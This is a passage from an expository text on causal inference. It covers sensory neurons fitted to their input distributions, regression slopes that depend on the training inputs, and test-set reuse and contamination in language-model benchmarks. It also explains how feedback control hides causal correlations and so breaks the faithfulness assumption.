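Experiments on another blowfly neuron, H1, did change the inputs. H1 responds to horizontal motion, so the experimenters used a moving pattern of black and white stripes and changed the variance of its velocity (Gepner, Wolk and colleagues, 2018, *Variance adaptation in navigational decision making*). When the variance rose, H1's response curve became shallower and covered a wider range of velocities, and when it fell, the reverse happened (Koren and Panzeri, 2026, *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*).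 Gepner and colleagues report that H1 rescales its input by the standard deviation and that this maximizes the information it transmits.

Rescaling helps because the best response to a velocity depends on its place in the cumulative distribution. If velocities follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10, the best response to a velocity of 10 is 84% of the way up the neuron's range, because 84% of velocities are lower. If the standard deviation rises to 30, the best response to the same velocity is only 63% of the way up. A neuron that kept its old curve would now respond to about half of all velocities in the top or bottom 2.3% of its range, and it would barely distinguish the velocities at each end.

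Researchers have applied the theory in the opposite direction in the fruit-fly embryo. Bicoid, a protein whose concentration varies along the embryo's length, controls how strongly cells express the gene *hunchback*. Tkačik, Callan and Bialek (2007), in *Information flow and optimization in transcriptional control*, used measurements of the Bicoid and Hunchback proteins in about 11,000 nuclei from nine embryos. They took the response curve and its noise as given and calculated which distribution of Bicoid concentrations would transmit the most information. The maximum was 1.7 bits, and the measured information was 1.5 ± 0.15 bits, about 90% of the maximum.

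Because this system is noisy, a uniform output is no longer best. When the noise is small, each output level should occur in inverse proportion to its noise, so a level with twice the noise should occur half as often. The embryo's noise is too large for that formula, so Tkačik and colleagues found the optimum numerically. It has peaks at low and high Hunchback levels, with some intermediate values, and the measured distribution has the same general shape, even though they fitted no free parameters.

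The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an unfitted system can also come close to the maximum. In the four-level sensor above, a straight-line response that ignores the input distribution transmits 87% of the maximum. The agreement in shape is stronger evidence. Tkačik and colleagues also caution that Bicoid controls several genes, that many of those genes have other inputs, and that the experiment did not aim to sample all nuclei fairly.

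In *Positional information, in bits*, Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012) found that Hunchback carries 2.26 ± 0.04 bits about a cell's position along the middle 80% of the embryo. This is more than the 1.7 bits that the 2007 calculation gave as the maximum the Bicoid–Hunchback link can transmit. If Hunchback received information about position only through Bicoid, it could not exceed that maximum, so either Hunchback has other inputs or the earlier data overstated the noise. The 90% figure therefore describes a simplified system with one input and may not show how efficiently the embryo uses Hunchback.

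The calculations and experiments varied different parts of each system:

| System | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowfly contrast cells | Natural contrast distribution | Response curve, in the calculation | Curve resembles the cumulative distribution |
| Blowfly H1 neuron | Type of stimulus | Velocity variance, by the experimenters | Curve rescales with the standard deviation |
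| Bicoid–Hunchback | Response curve and noise | Bicoid distribution, in the calculation | 1.5 of a possible 1.7 bits |

Only the H1 experiments directly show that the input distribution affects the mechanism. In the embryo, a match between the Bicoid concentrations and the response curve would look the same whether evolution adjusted the concentrations, the curve or both. Tkačik and colleagues treat the curve as fixed because that seemed more appropriate for gene regulation. They contrast this with the senses, where the environment sets the inputs and the nervous system adjusts to them.

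### Slow and fast fitting

Whether a mechanism changes along with its inputs depends on how quickly it adapts. In the sensor example, suppose the inputs shift from p(x) = 2x to a uniform distribution. A curve that only evolution can change will still be x² the next day, while one that adapts quickly will become f(x) = x, the new cumulative distribution.

| Situation | Average output | Information with four levels |
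|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.50 | 2.00 bits |
| After the shift, curve stays at x² | 0.33 | 1.78 bits |
| After the shift, curve adapts to x | 0.50 | 2.00 bits |

Reweighting the old records to match the new inputs gives a predicted average output of 0.33. This is correct for the slow curve, because over this period the change is an ordinary covariate shift, but the sensor works less well. For the fast curve, the prediction is wrong, but the sensor keeps working well. A trained neural network that no longer updates resembles the slow curve in this respect, although training takes far less time than evolution.

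Some neurons adapt to a change in their inputs in under a second. In *Shifts in Coding Properties and Maintenance of Information Transmission during Adaptation* (2007), Maravall, Petersen and colleagues vibrated the whiskers of anaesthetized rats and switched the variance of the movement every five seconds between two levels, one about twice the other. In nine of the ten neurons they analysed in detail, the firing rate settled within 150 to 550 milliseconds after a switch. The response curves for high and low variance coincided when the researchers divided each input by its standard deviation, and these neurons conveyed about the same amount of information in both conditions.

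Gepner and colleagues found similar rescaling in behaviour. They exposed crawling fruit-fly larvae to fluctuating light, or to red light that activated genetically modified smell receptors, and switched the variance of the changes in light intensity between two levels that differed ninefold. The larvae's decisions to turn were more sensitive to a given change when the variance was low. Sensitivity fell quickly after the variance rose and recovered more slowly after the variance fell.

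An ideal observer estimating the variance would show the same asymmetry. Suppose the standard deviation could be either 1 or 3, a ninefold difference in variance. A single change of 6 is about three million times more likely if the standard deviation is 3. A single change can favor a standard deviation of 1 by at most a factor of three, which happens when the change is exactly 0. The observer therefore needs many small changes to establish that the variance has dropped. A model using the old response curve could stay accurate for longer after a fall in variance than after a rise.

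Other adjustments happen as an animal develops. *Efficient information coding and degeneracy in the nervous system* (Seenivasan and Narayanan, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers closed one eye, exposed young animals to particular tones or blocked a nostril, and found matching changes in the visual cortex, auditory cortex or olfactory neurons. Cells also use homeostatic control to keep their activity within safe limits while they adapt.

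A system that adapts quickly can still be predictable. If H1 always divides velocity by its recent standard deviation, its response follows a fixed rule given both quantities. A model that includes recent variance as a cause can therefore predict the response after a shift, just as adding the specialist team to the hospital model accounted for the change in patients' risk. The rule for adapting probably evolved slowly and could still fail in conditions that the fly's ancestors never met.

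### How much a match proves

A match between a mechanism and its inputs does not prove that selection optimized either one. Tkačik and Walczak (2011), in *Information transmission in genetic regulatory networks*, call optimization a strong assumption and note that gene networks "need not be optimized at all". They defend the assumption because it yields testable predictions and may be nearly true in some biological settings.

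Ordinary chemistry can also produce a rough match. Tkačik and Walczak describe how a gene's response flattens once regulatory proteins occupy all its binding sites, which tends to produce an S-shaped curve. The cumulative distribution of any bell-shaped set of inputs is S-shaped too. A similar general shape is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is fitted to its inputs, and a match in the curve's position and width is better.

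Experiments that change the inputs provide the strongest evidence, because they directly test whether inputs affect the mechanism. Seenivasan and Narayanan distinguish them from studies that only compare a response with natural inputs. The work on H1, the rat neurons and the larvae is experimental in this sense, while Laughlin's data and the Bicoid data are not. These experiments show that present inputs change the mechanism, but not that ancient inputs shaped it, so researchers studying evolutionary fitting mostly have to rely on matches between mechanisms and natural inputs.

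Evidence that a mechanism depends on its input distribution need not show that the mechanism is optimal. Evolution could fit a response to its inputs but stop well short of the best possible curve, as with x^1.5 in the earlier table. The input distribution would still influence the mechanism, and the causal test would still give the wrong direction.

### Information, reward and energy

Maximizing information is only one possible goal. Park and Pillow illustrate this with two students taking a multiple-choice test with four options per question. One can always rule out two wrong options but has to guess between the other two. The other picks the right answer 80% of the time, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three options. The first student has slightly more information per question (1 bit versus 0.96) but scores only 50%, compared with 80% for the second.

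How well an optimal code matches the blowfly data depends on the assumed goal. Park and Pillow compared Laughlin's ten points with codes that minimize the average error raised to some power, where maximizing information is the limit as the power approaches zero. The best match on their grid was a power of one half, which reduced the root-mean-square error of the fit from 0.051 to 0.015. Some improvement is to be expected because the power was adjustable. They acknowledge that the result also depends on the scale they used to measure contrast.

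Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, derived the same curve from a different assumption, that higher contrast signals a better food source. Under this assumption, the fly loses more reward by confusing two very different contrasts than by confusing two similar ones. The code that minimizes the expected loss of reward has no free parameters and is the same as the code for a power of one half. This supports the reward explanation, although an estimate of one half already existed when they published the derivation. They call the blowfly result anecdotal, because nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness.

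Changing what the sensor optimizes does not remove the link between mechanism and inputs. For a sensor with many output levels, the slope that minimizes the average error to the power r is proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1/(1+r). When r is one half and p(x) = 2x, the best curve is x^(5/3) instead of x². The covariance between the log slope and the input density falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but the causal test still gives the wrong direction. The blowfly dispute is more about how the inputs shaped the response than whether they did.

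However, a change in the goal can change a mechanism even when the inputs stay the same. Schaffner and colleagues asked people to choose which of two striped patches was closer to diagonal. In one condition, every correct answer earned the same amount. In the other, the payment rose with how diagonal the chosen patch was. Both conditions used the same distribution of orientations, in which nearly horizontal and vertical patches were the most common. Accuracy on the rarer diagonal patches, relative to the common ones, improved more when payment depended on orientation. This agrees with the prediction that people devote more of their limited precision to rare cases when errors there lose more money. In a mechanised graph, the payment rule needs its own edge to the perceptual mechanism.

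Koren and Panzeri review work showing that when neural activity uses a lot of energy, the best code favours low firing rates over using all rates equally often. Suppose four response levels require 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. Using them equally often transmits 2 bits and takes 1.5 units on average. Using them with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 transmits 1.64 bits and takes 0.73 units, which saves about half the energy and keeps 82% of the information.

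More than one explanation can fit the same response when several goals and constraints are possible. Park and Pillow suggest using the theory in reverse to infer from a neuron's response which inputs it evolved to handle. This would exploit a failure of independence in the information sense, because the mechanism would be evidence about its past inputs. But the inference depends on the assumed goal. A response curve of x² implies an input density of 2x if the sensor maximizes information, but a density proportional to x^1.5 if it minimizes the average square root of the error.

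Park and Pillow encountered this ambiguity with a recording from the H1 neuron. When they assumed the bell-shaped input distribution used in the laboratory, an error power of 5.75 best matched the neuron's response. The best match rose to 8.5, and the fit improved, when they assumed inputs with more extreme values, as in the turns of free-flying blowflies. They do not interpret either number as an estimate of what the neuron optimizes.

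### Mechanisms that do not adapt

One of the ten rat neurons that Maravall and colleagues analysed in detail did not adapt. Its firing rate jumped at each change in variance and stayed at the new level, its response curve did not rescale, and it did not maintain the information it conveyed. Maravall and colleagues suggest it may have been an incoming fibre from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, or a fast-spiking cortical cell. During the experiment, reweighting would have worked for this neuron but not for the other nine. Evolution may nevertheless have fitted its fixed curve to the whisker movements that rats usually experience.

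These studies do not show how common fitting is. Tkačik and colleagues, for instance, chose the embryo because it looked like a promising place to test their theory. They also analysed an artificial gene circuit in the bacterium *E. coli* and calculated that it could transmit about 3.5 bits, enough for 10 to 12 distinguishable levels of expression. It is unknown whether the bacterium uses that capacity in nature, so there is no evidence that the circuit's natural inputs match it.

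Two mechanisms that fit their inputs equally well may respond differently to a new change. Seenivasan and Narayanan point out that neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, can transmit information about an animal's location with similar efficiency despite having different combinations of ion channels, cell shapes and synapses. A change that increases information transfer in one animal may reduce it in another, because their neurons reached that efficiency in different ways. Matching response curves are therefore not enough to predict how mechanisms will behave when their components change.

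## Trained models as mechanisms fitted to their training data

A trained predictor is also a mechanism, because it turns an input into a prediction by a fixed rule. Training picks a rule with low average error on the training data, where common inputs count for more than rare ones. The rule can therefore depend on P(X) even if the world's P(Y|X) never changes. In a mechanised graph, this dependence is an edge from M_X to the predictor's mechanism variable.

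### A straight line through a curve

Suppose y = x² exactly, and an engineer fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. If they are uniform between 1 and 2, the covariance is 15/4 − 3/2 × 7/3 = 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3.

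| Training inputs | Best line | Typical error for x from 0 to 1 | Typical error for x from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 2.17 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Typical error here means root-mean-square error. Each line fitted to a narrow range of inputs predicts well within that range and poorly elsewhere, and the line fitted to the wide range is mediocre everywhere.

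*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) argues that leaving the input distribution out of a regression is valid only if the model is correct. Statisticians often leave it out on the grounds that a regression only describes how Y responds to X. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove that, if the average of Y at each X stays fixed, the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on P(X) if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of X. Two studies can therefore measure the same variables, fit the same model and report different slopes without either making a mistake. A narrow range of inputs also hides the nonlinearity. For example, a straight line fits x² between 0 and 0.1 with a typical error below 0.001.

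The slope also depends on which inputs happen to be sampled. A line through the curve at x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 has a slope of 0.6, and a line through x = 0.6 and x = 0.9 has a slope of 1.5, even though y has no noise. The usual formula for a slope's uncertainty does not account for this variation. In Buja and colleagues' analysis of homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the usual formula gave the share of industrial property a t-statistic of 2.8, while a formula that allows for nonlinearity and uneven noise gave 1.5. Most analysts would accept the first value as evidence of an association but not the second.

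### When the dependence disappears

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses the same idea to define a well-specified model as one whose fitted parameters are the same for every acceptable input distribution. Distributions that cannot determine the parameters, such as a single repeated value of x, are not acceptable. If the engineer adds an x² term to the line, the fit recovers y = x² whether the inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2, so the edge from M_X to the predictor disappears.

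With limited data, some dependence remains even when the model is correct. Suppose the noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the engineer has 100 inputs spread between 0 and 1. The fitted curve then has a standard error of about 0.015 at x = 0.5 and about 0.30 at x = 2.

A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can learn the curve without being given the formula, but it needs training data across the inputs people will use it on. One simple flexible model divides the range from 0 to 2 into intervals of 0.1 and predicts the average y in each. If it has 1,000 training cases, each with a 99% chance of lying between 0 and 1, an interval above 1 gets one case on average and has a 37% chance of getting none.

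More data between 0 and 1 would not help with predictions above x = 1. If the true curve were x² up to 1 and the straight line 2x − 1 after that, the training data would be identical, and so would the trained model, but the correct answer at x = 2 would be 3 instead of 4. Predictions above 1 depend on the form of the model and the training method, because the data contain nothing about the curve there.

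If the training inputs cover the new range, an engineer can weight the training cases in the same way as the hospital's test cases. An engineer who has data from 0 to 2 but expects inputs only from 1 to 2 would give the data below 1 no weight and get the line with slope 3.

New inputs don't change a frozen model, so under covariate shift, reweighting its test errors estimates its error on the new inputs where they overlap with the old ones. Retraining can change the model's errors, so the old test errors may not apply afterward. If the engineer retrains the first line on inputs between 1 and 2, its typical error between 0 and 1 rises from 0.07 to 1.16, although the relation between x and y has not changed.

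### Choosing models by their test scores

Engineers estimate a model's accuracy by testing it on data kept out of training. The estimate is reliable if nothing about the model depends on those particular cases. It becomes too optimistic when people use the test scores to decide which model to keep or what to try next.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 101 models all guess at random. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points around 50%, and the best one gets about 54%. An engineer then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer of all 101 on each question. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set, six standard deviations above chance, but only 50% on new questions.

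*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes the general problem that each analysis depends on the results of earlier analyses of the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) bases a solution on differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people in a data set. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one case in the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If an engineer asks for 100 scores, each with ε = 0.01, replacing one test case changes the probability of any sequence of scores by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7, even if the engineer chooses each model after seeing the previous scores. The final model therefore cannot depend much on any single test case, so its test score stays close to its score on new cases.

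One way to get this protection is to add random noise to each score. In the voting example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would reduce the combined model's test score from about 60% to about 53%. It would also hide real differences of a few points between models, which engineers often want to measure.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

The voting example is close to the worst possible use of a test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of ordinary reuse in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been using to compare models for almost ten years. They took the new images from the same sources as the old ones and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

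Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If reuse of the test set had caused the rest of the drop, they should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning on it. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score 68.6%. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. The ranking of the models barely changed on either benchmark.

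Recht and colleagues mainly blame small differences in the images. For ImageNet, they asked several workers whether each candidate image showed a given object, and recorded how many said yes. They then drew three test sets from the same candidates.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
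| 93% | +2.1 points |

The images in all three sets were correctly labeled, but accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. The main results use the 73% set because its share was closest to the 71% that Recht and colleagues measured for the original images. The models seem to have been fitted to one distribution of photographs and then tested on a slightly harder one.

This does not rule out the possibility that test-set reuse inflated scores. If it had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would look the same and later models would not lose more than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this probably requires new images from exactly the original distribution, which they could not obtain. They suggest two reasons why reuse may have had little effect. Researchers may in effect have acted only on clear improvements, which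 limits how much they learn from a test set, and the models people train may be too similar for selection to exploit the quirks of one set of images.

### Test questions in the training data

Choosing models by their test scores leaks information about the test set slowly, but language models can learn the questions directly because developers train them on huge amounts of public text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers can collect web pages that include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They can also add similar questions during later training, sometimes deliberately. Removing exact copies of the questions leaves paraphrases in the training data.

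*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct test of benchmark leakage in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model then wrote out that question and its reference answer in full, although neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

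The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last on the adjusted score, but that score is a harsh estimate of its ability because it gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others. On HumanEval, it solved all of the few problems it had not reproduced. Either the model needed the leaks less than the adjusted score implies, or it had also seen questions it did not reproduce. The test is strong evidence that the questions were in the training data, but much weaker evidence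 of how many points they added.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) estimates the effect of training on test questions by comparing accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on paraphrases. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, this training raised accuracy on the originals by about 19 points relative to the paraphrases, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

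These findings are compatible. Contamination changes a ranking only if some models gain much more from it than others, and Xiao and Cheng estimate that the difference must reach about 16 points to change the order noticeably. Their 47 models come mostly from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and 95% of the differences they measured were below 4 points. ERNIE and DeepSeek differ far more in how many questions leaked, so contamination may affect the rankings of newer models even if it had little effect on those of the earlier generation.

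Comparisons with modified questions also need a model that never saw the originals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to 89 familiar tasks lowered the scores of two coding agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The agents may have memorised solutions to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions in one benchmark, HellaSwag, lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points, because the new wording made the questions harder.

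*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports more specific evidence from Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work on a command line, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts from a single attempt at each task, so they are approximate.

### Selective reporting and replacement tests

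A developer can also gain from a leaderboard without seeing any test questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the private tests are visible in the Arena's data.

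The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena test prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of questions that Arena visitors ask. But like the line with slope 3, the model is fitted to its training inputs, so the gain may not carry over to people who ask for other things.

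Replacing a contaminated benchmark helps for a while. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. By July 2026, OpenAI was auditing SWE-bench Pro too, after the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise alone does not show how much the models improved. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

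A test that nobody has seen before avoids leakage. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate new questions from recent scientific preprints every six months, use them once and then publish them. They compared scores on these questions with scores on public benchmarks and found the largest gaps in the Qwen and Phi model families. But the new questions also test different skills, such as putting shuffled sentences back in order. On that task, Qwen3-14B scored about 5% and the smaller Qwen3-8B about 30%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the larger model was probably failing to answer in the required format. A gap between scores on public and new questions can therefore reflect formatting failures as well as contamination.

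## Feedback control and the correlations it hides

Training usually stops once a model has been fitted to its inputs, but a feedback controller keeps adjusting for as long as it runs. It measures a variable, compares it with a target value (the *set point*) and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats and cruise controls work this way, and so do the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. Such self-regulation is called *homeostasis*, especially in living things. Because the controller has to offset whatever would disturb the variable, the variable can be almost uncorrelated with its real causes in the data.

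### A thermostat's records

Suppose an unheated house settles at the outdoor temperature D and the heater adds O degrees, so the room temperature is P = D + O. The outdoor temperature has a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and holds the room at 20 + e, where e is a small error, independent of the weather, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The heater output must therefore be O = 20 + e − D.

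The covariance between heater output and outdoor temperature is −25, so their correlation is almost exactly −1. Heater output and room temperature share only the error e, so their covariance is 0.01 and their correlation is 0.01/(5 × 0.1) = 0.02.

| Pair | Direct effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature and room | 1 degree per degree | 0 |
| Heater output and room | 1 degree per degree | 0.02 |
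| Outdoor temperature and heater output | None (only through the room) | −1.00 |

Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03 in 1,000 independent readings, so an analyst would probably miss the correlation of 0.02. Regressing room temperature on heater output gives a slope of 0.0004 instead of 1.

Exact records of both causes would solve the problem, because P = D + O holds on every reading. But sunshine and draughts also affect a house. If the weather station captures 90% of the variance of all the disturbances, a variance of 2.5 remains. With the station's reading held fixed, the estimated effect of the heater is then 0.01/(0.01 + 2.5), or about 0.004. Tighter control makes the estimate smaller.

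### Faithfulness

Causal discovery algorithms infer a causal graph from data, often by checking which variables are statistically independent. Many assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph and not from causal effects cancelling. Under this assumption, one would infer from the thermostat's records that the weather does not affect the room.

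Effects cancel only if one mechanism's parameters match another's. Suppose the room's temperature changes by *a* degrees for each degree outdoors and by *b* degrees for each unit of heat, and heater output changes by *s* units per degree outdoors. The total effect of the weather on the room is *a* + *bs*, which is zero only if *s* = −*a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 2, *s* has to be −0.4. If the owner insulates the house and *a* falls to 0.4, *s* has to become −0.2 to keep the total effect at zero. A change in the room's mechanism therefore changes how heater output depends on the weather, and this dependence of one mechanism on another is a mechanism edge.

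Nobody has to calculate the new value of s. The thermostat's rule of adding heat when the room is cold stays the same, and its response to room temperature produces the match. Whether the mechanisms look linked depends on which variables the model includes, as with the hospital's specialist team. A model of the full feedback loop needs no mechanism edge, but a model that treats heater output as a function of the weather needs one.

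In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) points out that when two causal paths cancel exactly, a false graph can fit the data perfectly. For the thermostat, that graph has arrows into the heater from both the weather and the room. The arrow from the room is correct, since the thermostat responds to the room, but the graph omits the arrows into the room from the weather and the heater.

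### Correlations in simulated controllers

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error:

dO/dt = k(R − P), with P = O + D

R is the set point, and k sets how strongly the controller reacts. The controller settled in about 0.01 seconds, while the disturbance varied over about one second. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the variable it controlled. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable was 0.043, and Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Every pair of variables with a direct causal link therefore had a correlation near zero, and the only strong correlation was between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link.

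The correlation between output and controlled variable is near zero because a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long run, not because two paths cancel. With a constant set point, the controlled variable determines how fast the output O changes. The product of O and its rate of change is the rate of change of O²/2, so its total over a run depends only on where O starts and ends. The average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, whatever the value of k, so collecting more data does not make the dependence show up in the correlation.

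Kennaway also gives an example with a single physical link, a capacitor. The current through it is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so the two are uncorrelated even though the voltage fully determines the current. Frequent readings would reveal the relationship, but if the voltage varies randomly and the readings are far enough apart, no statistical measure can detect it.

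### Perfect adaptation

Some systems respond to a lasting change in their input and then return to their original state. Blom and Mooij (2023), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study this behaviour, called *perfect adaptation*. One of their examples is a simple model of a viral infection, with target cells T, infected cells I and an immune response E:

dT/dt = σ − d_T·T − βTI

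dI/dt = (βT − d_I − kE)·I

dE/dt = (aI − d_E)·E

Here σ is the rate at which the body produces target cells, β is the infection rate, k is the rate at which the immune response kills infected cells, and the d terms are loss rates. The immune response grows when aI exceeds d_E and shrinks when aI is below d_E. It can settle only when I = d_E/a, and σ does not appear in that formula.

As an invented example, let d_T = 0.1, β = 0.001, d_I = 0.5, k = 0.01, a = 0.001 and d_E = 0.1.

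| Situation | Target cells | Infected cells | Immune response |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| σ doubles to 400 | 2,000 | 100 | 150 |
| σ = 200, infected cells die faster (d_I = 0.7) | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| σ = 200, immune response fades faster (d_E = 0.2) | 667 | 200 | 17 |

Doubling the supply of target cells causes a temporary rise in infections, which strengthens the immune response until infections return to 100. A drug that killed infected cells faster would not lower their number in the long run, because the immune response would weaken to compensate. Changing the immune response itself does alter the number of infected cells. These results do not require finely tuned parameters, because the immune response works like Kennaway's controller, with d_E/a as the set point.

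Blom and Mooij also examined published measurements of three proteins, RAF, MEK and ERK, in individual human immune cells. In the textbook account, RAF activates MEK, which activates ERK. RAF and MEK were strongly dependent, but MEK and ERK showed no detectable dependence. A MEK inhibitor lowered ERK, as expected, but also raised RAF and MEK. A model with feedback from ERK predicts those increases, but a simple chain from RAF to ERK does not.

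This is suggestive evidence for feedback but not for perfect adaptation in particular. The feedback model does not predict the missing dependence between MEK and ERK either, and Blom and Mooij note that ERK levels were low, perhaps because the experimenters measured them too late. They do not claim that their model realistically describes the cells.

### Why exact cancellation is not improbable

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines give the standard defence of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation has probability zero. If s were drawn at random from a continuous range, it would almost never equal −a/b exactly.

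Near-cancellation is more likely than exact cancellation and causes the same trouble in a finite sample. According to *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026), Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that the set of near-violations grows quickly as the definition of "near" loosens. Suppose s is uniform between −1 and 0, and a data set cannot reveal an effect when s is within 0.01 of the value that cancels it exactly. The chance of missing the effect is then 2%. Across 50 independent cases, the chance of missing at least one is 64%.

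Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects to the assumption that parameters are drawn at random. Rational numbers also have probability zero in a random draw from the number line, but people use them constantly because they do not find numbers that way. Organisms with badly balanced mechanisms tended to die, so balanced mechanisms are far more common among survivors than a random draw would suggest. Biologists also choose to study systems that stay stable. Andersen concludes that they should expect at least one misleading independence in any such system.

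Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. These slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to regulate sodium and potassium. Andersen argues that internal salinity is therefore independent of external salinity over the slugs' natural range. But the biological study that Andersen quotes reports that both ions fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity, so regulation probably weakens the dependence without removing it.

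Weinberger argues that the probability-zero defence does not apply to feedback, because homeostasis does not depend on two paths having matching strengths. A controller brings its variable back to the set point over a wide range of parameters. In the viral model, I returns to d_E/a for any value of σ that allows the infection to persist. The defence is still reasonable for systems without regulation or selection, where nothing would make the parameters match.

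Weinberger also thinks that these violations do little harm if the causal model matches the time scale of the data. Turning on an oven warms a thermostat-controlled kitchen for a few minutes but does not affect its average temperature over a month, so a monthly model can leave the oven out. Such a model can describe the kitchen as it is, but it can't be used to work out what would happen without the thermostat.

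### What regulation leaves visible

Control is never perfect, and the remaining error can contain information. Suppose the thermostat adds 49 degrees of heat for every degree that the room falls below its usual temperature. Each degree of change outdoors then changes the room temperature by 1/50 of a degree, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Room and outdoor temperatures are now perfectly correlated, so a precise thermometer would reveal the weather's effect. But heater output is highest when the room is coldest, so its correlation with room temperature is −1, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the heater cools the room.

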